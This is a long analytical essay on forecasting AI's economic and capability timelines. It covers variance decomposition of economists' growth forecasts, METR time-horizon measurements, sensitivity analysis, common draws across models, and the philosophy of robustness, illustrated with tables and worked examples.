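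The factor p(1 − p) is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25. At 14% it is about half that, and at 2% it is 0.02. An unlikely scenario can still contribute a lot to the variance if its expected outcome is different enough, because the gap is squared. If economists had expected rapid progress to add three points to growth instead of one, and the variance inside each scenario had stayed the same, differences between the scenarios would have accounted for about a third of the total variance.

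Disagreement about which scenario will arrive accounts for even less of the total variance. Its contribution is the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by d². A quarter of economists put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less and a quarter at 20% or more, which suggests a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points. The variance is then 0.1², or 0.01, so the contribution is 0.01d². This is about 0.4% of the total variance, close to the published 0.3%.

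With a one-point gap in growth between scenarios, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is could contribute at most about 5%, a third of the 16.1% that comes from disagreement within scenarios. It would reach that maximum if 14% of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other 86% were certain it would not happen, which is the most they could disagree while keeping the same average. The split for 2030 is lopsided almost entirely because economists thought rapid progress unlikely and expected it to add about one point to growth.

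The method can give the opposite result. In an example from the paper's appendix, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The scenarios account for 89% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur contributes more than three times as much as disagreement about growth within each scenario.

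### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues contrast their result with the view of the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote from 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thinks forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less about AI's current economic effects, the speed of adoption, or how well AI's output can replace people's. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he also called for more theory and bottom-up modelling of how capabilities grow.

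Some of the disagreement between published forecasts may come from assuming different kinds of AI. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.07 percentage points is for AI that speeds up a small share of existing tasks, while models of explosive growth assume AI that can do both production and research. Karger and colleagues accept that these positions are partly compatible, because each side may be right about the kind of AI it has in mind.

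Cunningham's explanation fits the survey results poorly, though. If beliefs about AI drove economists' forecasts, those who thought rapid progress more likely should have expected much more growth. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6% for 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest, and the two groups' ranges overlapped heavily. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the order reversed, with 3.3% for the first group and 3.5% for the rest.

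There are several reasons to doubt the exact split. One is that the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, even though economists disagreed more about the probability of slow progress than about the probability of rapid progress. An economist who expects slow progress has a lower average for the merged scenario than one who expects moderate progress, so the calculation wrongly counts their disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics.

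This error can be estimated from the median growth forecasts for the three scenarios, which were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Treating all three separately raises the scenarios' share of the variance from 5% to about 8.5%. Disagreement about which scenario arrives would then account for between 1% and 3% instead of 0.3%. Disagreement within scenarios would shrink by a similar amount but would still be several times larger than disagreement about which one arrives.

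Respondents may also have imagined different AI when asked to assume "rapid" progress. Each scenario combines abilities in software, research and robotics, and someone could accept the label while assuming only some of them. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person might picture AI that barely qualifies and another might picture AI far beyond that. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that either could make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. But they found the written explanations fairly consistent, and people who departed from a scenario usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They conclude that ambiguity explains little of the variance.

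That reply is reasonable for the mix of abilities, but it doesn't address timing. The growth forecast for 2030 covers the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030. An economist who imagined the decisive advances coming in late 2030 would expect them to add almost nothing to that growth figure, while one who imagined them in 2027 could expect them to add a lot. Both would be answering the question correctly, but they would disagree about when AI advances.

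The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios leave the two decades after 2030 open. One economist explained a forecast by saying that AI's capabilities would converge by 2050 whichever scenario came first. Another might expect an early lead to keep widening. The 39.7% figure for participation in 2050 therefore mixes disagreement about economics with disagreement about AI progress after 2030, and the survey offers no way to separate them.

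Some respondents' answers also dropped out of the calculation. Karger and colleagues calculated each person's merged scenario by subtracting the rapid scenario from the unconditional forecast, which sometimes left a negative variance. Suppose an economist expects 2.5% growth overall, with a standard deviation of one point, and gives a 20% chance to rapid progress with 6% growth. The gap between scenarios alone implies a variance of about 3, but the overall forecast has a variance of only 1, so no merged scenario is consistent with these answers.

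The paper's main text says that the analysis excluded 11 to 21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question, because they were incoherent in this way. The appendix table gives lower figures, from 5.7 to 15.6%, with 7.0% for growth to 2030. Karger and colleagues note that the incoherence may come from the fitted curves rather than from what people believed. Either way, the filter tends to remove people who combine a sizeable chance of rapid progress with a large effect, and the scenario matters most for these people. The bias is probably modest for economists' growth forecasts, but the corresponding exclusion rate for AI professionals was 22.2%.

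Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the distributions, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. This makes sense for describing a panel, but some AI professionals forecast growth well above the cap. Cunningham was trying to explain why some people expect 30% growth and others expect almost no change. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not include the most extreme views about AI progress, and they suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data shown on the survey page.

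For growth to 2030, the survey is fairly good evidence that this panel of economists disagreed more about AI's effects than about its progress. The evidence is weaker for 2050. Cunningham could still be right about the much wider argument between economists who expect little change and technologists who expect an explosion.

### When AI overtakes a scenario

When Karger and colleagues wrote the survey, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time took a person about two hours. They cite METR's August 2025 figure of 2 hours 17 minutes in a background question. Task length therefore had to double less than twice in more than five years to reach the slow scenario's threshold of half of all 8-hour freelance jobs.

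According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of these tasks doubling every four months. At that pace, AI would have gone from 2 hours 17 minutes to 8 hours by about March 2026, and would reach 40 hours, roughly the moderate scenario's 5 days of work, around the end of the year. AI passed the 8-hour mark early, since the METR estimate that the Government Office for Science cites was already about 12 hours by February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for its own research and development were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

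METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, however, and a 50% success rate is far below the "almost all" in the moderate scenario. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and reports that AI did worse on messier ones. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. So the measurements can't show how close AI is to the moderate threshold.

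The length of the horizon is also less certain than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the 12-hour figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, so AI may not quite have reached the slow scenario's 8 hours by that February.

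AI looks less capable in data from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. AI had probably passed the 8-hour mark on METR's test tasks by early 2026, but it is less clear whether it can do half of all real 8-hour jobs as cheaply and reliably as a freelancer.

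Progress is uneven in other ways too. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A panel in 2030 has to pick the scenario that fits best overall, and it could still pick "slow" if household robots struggle with dishwashers, even when software has far exceeded that scenario's description.

This changes what the forecast of 2.0% growth under slow progress means. Respondents imagined AI as a capable assistant and little more. If the panel picks "slow" because of robotics, the condition will be met in name only, because the economy will contain AI programmers that the forecasters did not picture. If the panel picks another scenario, nobody can check the forecast.

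The unconditional forecasts would also need updating if the slow scenario became impossible. If its 38.6% probability went to the other two scenarios in proportion to their original probabilities, the probability of rapid progress would rise from 14% to about 23%. Expected growth to 2030, based on the economists' median forecast for each scenario, would rise from about 2.5% to 2.8%. The change is small because the economists expected similar growth in all three scenarios.

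A second survey suggests that the probabilities experts give to scenarios change more readily than their forecasts within each scenario. Karger and colleagues compared their results with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts that used the same scenarios in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the figure in the main survey. Their median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, but it is consistent with the idea that an analyst can keep the conditional forecasts and update only the probabilities.

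That works only while the condition still describes the same world, and reaching the same thresholds earlier changes that world. Many economists expected little growth because businesses need years to adopt a technology. If AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities in 2027 instead of late 2030, businesses have three more years to adopt it, so by those economists' reasoning the forecast for 2050 should rise. Future surveys could avoid this problem with questions about growth one, five and ten years after AI passes a stated threshold.

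## How to test what depends on a shared assumption

If several models take an assumption from the same scenario and it turns out to be wrong, all of their results may be wrong. Analysts can find out beforehand which conclusions are at risk by changing the assumption and rerunning the models, a form of sensitivity analysis. They rarely have time to test every assumption. The US Government Accountability Office's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, guidance for cost estimators on public projects, tells them to always include assumptions that they made for lack of knowledge or that are outside their control, and most context assumptions about AI are both.

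### When inputs move together

In *one-at-a-time* analysis, the analyst changes one input, keeps the others fixed and records how much the result changes. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. Computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

| Growth of computation | Growth of algorithms | Years to the milestone | Delay |
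|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 3.7 | – |
| 2× | 3× | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 4× | 1.5× | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 8.4 | 4.7 |

A one-at-a-time analysis would stop after the third row. Its reader would probably add the two delays and expect a delay of 2.9 years if both growth factors halved, but the combined delay is 4.7 years. The milestone is 13.3 doublings of effective compute away, and effective compute doubles about 3.6 times a year. Halving either growth factor removes one doubling a year. The first halving cuts the rate from 3.6 doublings a year to 2.6, and the second cuts it from 2.6 to 1.6, which is a larger proportional drop.

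An investment slump could well cause both losses. Companies would buy fewer chips, and algorithms would improve more slowly too, because companies find better ones largely by running experiments on those chips. They might also hire fewer researchers. If a slump would cause both losses, the middle two rows describe worlds that are less likely than the one in the last row, which the analysis left out.

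Inputs can also offset each other. Companies that can't get more chips have a stronger reason to make better use of the ones they have. If computation grew only twofold a year but algorithms sped up to fourfold, the milestone would take 4.4 years, and the 5.1 years found by changing one input at a time would be too pessimistic. If both rates are exogenous, the model can't show which effect is stronger, so the analyst has to decide.

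Risk models have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has three steps, each with a 20% chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.8% chance if the steps are independent, but a 20% chance if the same ability decides all three. Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Each estimated connection also adds another uncertain number. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical reason to keep the number of inputs small.

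### How much one input matters

One-at-a-time results also depend on how far the analyst chose to move each input. A fairer comparison gives every input a probability distribution and asks how much of the spread in the results would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value. This share is the *first-order sensitivity index*:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and X_i is the input. The numerator is the between-groups part of the law of total variance, so the share of variance in the economists' growth forecasts explained by their choice of AI scenario, about 5%, is a first-order index.

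In the example, suppose each growth rate independently has an even chance of halving. The four rows of the table are then equally likely, and the date has a standard deviation of 1.7 years. The average wait is 4.4 years if computation keeps its pace and 6.8 years if it slows. The variance between those two averages is 47% of the total, which is the index for computation. The index for algorithms is the same, so the two add up to 93%.

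The missing 7% is the *interaction*, the extra delay that occurs only when both rates halve. First-order indices always leave out interactions, which can account for all of the variation in a result. Suppose two countries each choose one of two technical standards at random, and a joint data centre goes ahead only if they choose the same one. After we learn one country's choice, the chance that the centre goes ahead is still 50%, so both indices are zero, although the two choices together determine the result. An input with a low first-order index may therefore still matter a lot. Analysts check this with a *total-effect index*, which adds all of an input's interactions to its first-order index. In the earlier example, the total-effect index for computation is 53%.

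Correlated inputs make the indices harder to interpret. If a single slump determines both rates, only the first and last rows of the table can occur, and the standard deviation rises to 2.3 years. Learning either rate reveals the other, so each has an index of 100%. An analyst can't tell from the indices which rate caused the delay, and would do better to treat the slump itself as the input.

### Common draws

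With several models, the analyst can draw a random value for each shared input, give that same set of values to every model, and repeat this thousands of times. Unlike a harmonised scenario, these *common draws* cover the whole range of each input. They also let the analyst track which results came from the same set of values.

Models A and B from the harmonisation example need 10,000 and 1,000 times today's effective compute. The table gives each model's date for the four combinations above.

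| Draw | Computation | Algorithms | Model A (years) | Model B (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4× | 3× | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2× | 3× | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4× | 1.5× | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2× | 1.5× | 8.4 | 6.3 |

In both models, the milestone arrives within six years in draws 1 to 3 and later in draw 4. Because the result changes in both models at once, it depends on the shared inputs. Whether the milestone arrives within four years depends partly on which model is right, because in draws 2 and 3 it does so in model B but not in model A.

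If each modeller drew values separately, this pattern would disappear. Each model would still exceed six years in a quarter of its runs, but if the runs were paired at random, both would do so only one time in 16, instead of one in four. Model B would give the later date in 5 of the 16 possible pairings, which can't happen if both models describe the same world.

The draws should keep any connection between inputs, so if a slump usually slows both rates, draw 4 should come up more often than draws 2 and 3.

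Analysts who store their model runs can also discard the ones that new evidence contradicts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a figure they had derived from METR's report. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth between May and November. Hardly any of the original runs had a speedup as large as 1.7, so the filtered forecast rests on a small, unusual subset. The forecast also depends on one outside estimate, so the filter would be worth repeating at both ends of the range that METR considered plausible.

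### Six climate models with the same uncertain inputs

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) reports a large test of this kind from climate economics. Six integrated assessment models used the same probability distributions for population growth, productivity growth, and *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The models ranged from one that treats the world as a single economy to one with 16 regions and a full simulation of the climate.

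Some of the models were too slow to run thousands of times, so each team ran its model 125 times, on a grid of five values for each input. The researchers fitted quadratic equations to the results, then put a million random draws from the distributions through the equations. The equations explained more than 99.5% of the variation in temperature on the grid.

The models represented technology too differently to share one productivity input, so each team adjusted its own model's settings until output per head grew faster or slower than in its baseline run by an agreed amount. The teams set all three inputs as deviations from their own baselines. The standard deviation for output per head was 1.12 percentage points a year, which came from a survey of 13 economists. For population it was 0.22 points.

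Gillingham and colleagues compared the spread between the models' average results with the total spread. They label their figures as shares of variance, but a note defines them as ratios of standard deviations, which must be squared to give shares of variance. The last column gives the squared figures.

| Result | Spread between models ÷ total spread | Share of variance between models |
|---|---|---|
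| World output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damage, 2100 (three models) | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 (three models) | 0.80 | 64% |

The standard deviation of temperature was 0.95°C in total but only 0.26°C between the models' averages. Someone who ran the six models on their usual settings and treated the differences between their results as the full uncertainty would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly four.

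The exception is the *social cost of carbon*, the value today of all future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The median was $18 a tonne in one model, $15 in another and $2 in the third, mainly because the third estimates much less damage from the same warming. The three shared inputs could not reproduce that difference in damage estimates, and the researchers had left damage out of the test because half the models don't calculate it.

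Productivity mattered most among the inputs. When Gillingham and colleagues widened its distribution by 1%, the spread of temperatures grew by 0.57%, compared with 0.39% for climate sensitivity and 0.05% for population. Compounding explains much of this. One standard deviation of extra productivity growth makes people about 2.7 times as rich by 2100 as in the baseline, while one standard deviation of extra population growth adds only about a fifth more people.

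They also tested what happens when inputs move together. Scholars disagree on whether faster population growth raises or lowers productivity, so they tried both in one of the models. A perfect correlation in either direction changed the spread of temperatures by only 9%. In the two-rate AI example, perfect correlation raises the spread by 36%. Correlation made little difference to the climate results because population hardly affected temperature, and an AI forecaster can't assume that computation or algorithms will have so little effect.

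The 7% figure probably understates how much the models differ, because it counts only differences between their averages. One extra degree of climate sensitivity adds about 0.4°C to the temperature in 2100 in some models and almost 1°C in others, but this difference doesn't appear in the "between models" column. Gillingham and colleagues also suspect that modellers adjusted their baselines over years of comparison exercises until the baselines looked alike.

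Applying this method to models of AI would need care. Quadratic equations fitted the climate models because those models' results change smoothly with the three inputs. In models where AI speeds up its own development, a small change in an input can turn slowing progress into runaway progress, and a smooth curve fitted to a few points would miss that jump.

### The inputs that drive AI models

The AI Futures Model has dozens of inputs, but a few largely determine its results. One of the most important for the date of the automated coder is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. What happens afterwards depends heavily on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

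Research taste can produce this kind of jump. If we count only improvements in taste and use Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs, the doublings got faster instead. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months when each is 20% longer than the last, and 17 months when each is 30% shorter. An analyst who varied the inputs only slightly around their medians would see only slowing progress and might conclude that research taste hardly matters.

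A single model run on typical input values can mislead. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that a run with every input at its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many runs with randomly sampled inputs.

The model allows inputs to move together. Its builders assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too. Doublings shortened by at least 30% each time in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of runs where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure the connection runs in that direction, because with a later start, more compute would be available to AI once it could do research. New evidence can also change several inputs at once. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that a forthcoming evaluation of research taste had led Lifland to raise two of the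 taste inputs and had influenced Halstead's values for the same two.

GATE has had less testing of this kind. Epoch AI describes each input in its documentation but doesn't rank them by influence, and warns that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its general patterns. The effective compute needed for full automation may well be the most important input, because GATE sets it in much the same way as Davidson's model, where lowering it moved the date by eight years. The three optional settings that slow growth would also be worth testing in all eight on-off combinations, because GATE's builders have shown their combined effect, but two of them might overlap or reinforce each other. These tests can give misleading results, because GATE searches for the best investment path and the search fails for some inputs. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs very slightly when a result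 looks odd. If the result then changes a lot, the search is probably at fault.

### One curve or another

In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code of the timelines model that accompanied AI 2027 and criticized a structural choice in it. One version of the model extended METR's time horizon along either an *exponential* curve, where every doubling takes the same amount of time, or a *superexponential* curve, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each curve about a 40% chance.

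As titotal pointed out, "superexponential" describes any curve that rises faster than an exponential, and there are infinitely many. Two such curves, each with three adjustable numbers, both fitted METR's data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Since the data fitted both, the choice between them depended on the forecasters' prior beliefs. titotal also objected that every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own measurement had wide error bars.

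A small calculation shows how much depends on the curve. Say the time horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling will take five months. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings away.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 35 months | 26 months |
| 10 working years | 52 months | 33 months |
| 100 working years | 68 months | 38 months |
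| Any length | Never | 50 months |

The effect of the requirement depends on the curve. Raising the requirement from one year to ten adds 17 months on the first curve and 7 months on the second. Two forecasters who disagree about the requirement can't tell how much that matters until they agree on which curve to use.

The model's builders chose a curve that bends upwards because an ordinary exponential never becomes infinite. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually, but the forecast depends on whether the bend comes before the automated coder or long after, and the argument gives little evidence about that.

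The later AI Futures Model was still sensitive to the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs in December 2025, switching to an exponential moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the doubling time was four months. A reader who made the same switch in the public version got 2042. Another reader was less concerned about the date than about whether even a very long time horizon on METR's tasks would mean that AI could do the work.

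In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues accepted both points. They wrote that disagreement about the curve "can lead to vastly different predictions" and that nobody knew which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They therefore added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder needs. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

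The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, meaning that engineers work twice as fast, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, which at Kokotajlo's estimate of five months each last 21 months and end in May 2028.

With only four doublings left, the shape of the curve matters much less. Making each doubling 10% shorter brings the date forward by three months, compared with 9 to 30 months for the time horizons in the table.

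The uplift method is also sensitive to its inputs. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by 12 months, and a doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it by 21 months. Making both changes delays it by 44 months, 11 months more than the sum of the separate delays.

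The estimates of current uplift and the doubling time could easily be wrong together, since both rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees. If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion, the estimate of current uplift is too high but the doubling time is right. If they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, both estimates are too optimistic.

Adding the anchors was an improvement because a reader who rejects the superexponential curve can now see a date that hardly depends on it. The three anchors gave similar dates, but they replace only one part of the model. They all use the same projections of compute and staff, so an investment slump would make all three dates later.

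### Tests aimed at a decision

A *threshold test* starts from a decision and looks for the value of an assumption at which the recommended option changes. A forecast can shift by years without changing the recommendation, though sometimes a few months is enough.

Suppose a government wants safety rules in force before the 10,000-fold milestone. A full licensing law would take four years. An emergency order would take a few months but would be cruder and cost more. The law is the better choice if the milestone is more than four years away, which requires effective compute to grow less than tenfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, computation would have to grow less than about 3.3-fold a year. It currently grows fourfold, so the emergency order is the better choice unless that figure falls by about 17%.

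If a slump slows both rates in the same proportion, a 9% fall in each is enough to change the recommendation, so testing one rate at a time makes the recommendation look about twice as secure as it is. Under the model that requires only a 1,000-fold increase, the recommendation changes only if computation growth drops below 1.9-fold. Between 1.9-fold and 3.3-fold, the two models lead to different policies, so it is worth finding out which model is better.

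When one mistake is much worse than another, a decision can be much less sensitive to an assumption than the forecast behind it is. Suppose the emergency order does one unit more harm than the law, and having no rules in time does ten units. A slump that halves both growth rates would move the milestone from 3.7 years away to 8.4. The order is the better choice unless the chance of a slump is above 90%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 20% and 70% would publish very different dates, but both would recommend the order.

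When models give different estimates of the size of an effect, analysts can compare how the models rank the options. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but still rank the same safeguard as more valuable, and that this shared ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

We still need to check whether the agreement comes from a shared input. For example, two risk models might each add a hazard for every month of a takeoff to a hazard for the total gain in capability. With invented numbers, the first model has a monthly hazard of 0.2 points and a capability hazard of 3 points. Both hazards are five times as large in the second model. One policy halves the monthly hazard, and the other halves the capability hazard.

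| Length of takeoff | Model | Gain from halving the monthly hazard | Gain from halving the capability hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | First | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | Second | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | First | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | Second | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The first policy ranks higher in both models if takeoff lasts 18 months, an AI Futures Project figure used in published risk models. The ranking flips at 15 months in each model, so the second policy ranks higher at 12 months. If takeoff could easily be shorter than 18 months, the models' agreement at 18 months is no evidence that the first policy is better. Running both models on the same sampled takeoff lengths would show this.

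Rankings also can't show whether the risk is high enough to justify acting at all. Suppose a government would halt development if the total hazard exceeded 10 points. For an 18-month takeoff, the first model gives a total of 6.6, so the government would let development continue, but the second gives 33, so it would stop it. For such decisions, Jackson and colleagues suggest cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher figures may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

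## What agreement between models shows

People tend to trust a result more when several forecasts agree on it. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they think this consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. They also admit that agreement between models might come from "shared blind spots". A reader has to know what the models have in common to judge which explanation is right.

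### The argument from robustness

Philosophers of science call a result *robust* if it holds across models that make different assumptions. The idea goes back to the ecologist Richard Levins, who wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of a population simplifies, so each is strictly false. Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting what they all imply. The argument has four steps.

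1. Several models give the same result.
2. The models differ in their assumptions.
3. So the result does not depend on any one of the assumptions that differ.
4. So the result is probably true.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 needs further support because the result may depend on an assumption that all the models make. In the earlier examples, model A needs 10,000 times today's effective compute and model B needs 1,000 times. Both reach their milestone within four years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. That result holds despite the tenfold difference in the compute requirement, but both runs assume the same growth rate, so they don't test it.

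The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments and experiments in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). His central condition was independence, meaning that methods that agree must be able to fail separately. His cautionary example was group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. A series of mathematical models had indicated that it was a weak force. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed the models in 1978 and found that they shared simplifications that worked against group selection. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before founding new groups, which erases most of the differences between groups.

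Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's argument in a 1993 paper. They argued that if we know one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true, even if we can't say which model is true. If we know all of them are false, their agreement gives us no reason to believe the result. If we don't know whether any of them is true, it is unclear how much their agreement supports the result. Orzack and Sober also doubted that anyone had explained what it means for two models to be independent.

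Levins replied the same year by splitting each model into a part that all the models share and a part that varies. If the result holds with every version of the varying part we try, and we have tried all the reasonable ones, then it follows from the shared part alone. Evidence for the shared part has to come from observation and experiment. On this reading, researchers can use robustness analysis to identify which assumption to test, but agreement between models doesn't replace the test.

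In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked whether the models used to project global warming meet the conditions. Her version of the missing premise is weaker than Orzack and Sober's. It requires only that at least one model in the set is probably accurate enough about the quantity in question, even if it is wrong in some details. Someone could defend that premise by pointing to the models' past performance, or by showing that the set covers the plausible range of assumptions. Parker found neither defence good enough in general. Research institutes contribute whatever models they have, nobody chooses the set to cover the possibilities, and the models share gaps in scientific understanding and limits on computing power. She concluded that agreement alone gives little extra reason to believe the projections, not that they were wrong.

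Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher, defended the climate models on grounds close to Levins's. In *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015), she pointed out that physics and many kinds of observation support the part the models share, the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The models also reproduce a range of past measurements. The evidence for warming therefore includes more than the number of models that agree on it.

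AI timelines models have much less of this support. They share roughly one assumption, that AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows. This has held over several orders of magnitude, but Sarma and colleagues note that the step from matching the brain's computation to matching its abilities is "assumed rather than demonstrated". None of the current models' dates for human-level AI has arrived, so the models have no track record of predicting it. If several of them imply that slower compute growth delays the automated coder, Levins's defence works fairly well, because that conclusion follows from the shared assumption, which has the best evidence. The defence works badly for a shared date, which also depends on growth rates and on how much effective compute is enough.

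### How many models a group is worth

Statistics gives a measure of how much independence matters. Suppose n models each forecast a date. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The average of the n forecasts then has an error variance of

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Inside the first brackets, nσ² adds up the models' own variances, and the other term adds up the covariances between them. An average of m independent models would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of models*:

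m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. Five models with r = 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6.

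High correlation also makes the models' results look alike. The expected variance among the forecasts is σ²(1 − r), which shrinks as r grows. The table assumes five models, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of three years.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models | Most that any number could be worth | Typical spread between models (years) | Typical error of their average (years) |
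|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | No limit | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The group in the last row has the least accurate average of the four, but someone who sees only the published dates would trust that group most, because its forecasts lie within a year or so of each other.

Climate researchers can estimate the effective number because they have observations to compare with their models. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler found in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011) that 24 models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. AI forecasters have no such observations for the milestones they care about most, so they have to guess r from what their models share. The formula also assumes that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, which is never quite true. I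 would not read much into the difference between 1.5 and 2, but even a rough guess at r is enough to show that five similar models provide much less evidence than five independent ones.

### How harmonising creates agreement

Giving two models the same input can make their results closer without making either more accurate. Suppose each model's forecast contains an error from an outside input, such as the growth of compute, with a variance of 4, and an error from the model itself, with a variance of 1. All the errors are independent and measured in years.

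| Where the input comes from | Variance of the gap between the models | Error variance of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Each modeller makes a separate estimate | 10 | 2.5 |
| Both use the same single estimate | 2 | 4.5 |
| Both use the average of two separate estimates | 2 | 2.5 |

When the two models use separate estimates of the input, each forecast has an error variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the input and 1 from the model itself. The gap between the forecasts has a variance of 5 + 5 = 10, and their average has an error variance of 10 / 4 = 2.5. When the models share one estimate, the input's error is the same in both forecasts, so it cancels out of the gap and leaves a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The average keeps the input's full variance of 4 and adds 0.5 from the models' own errors, for a total of 4.5. Sharing the estimate therefore reduces the typical gap from 3.2 years to 1.4,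 but raises the typical error of the average from 1.6 years to 2.1. The forecasts' errors now have a correlation of 0.8, so the two models together are as informative as about 1.1 independent models.

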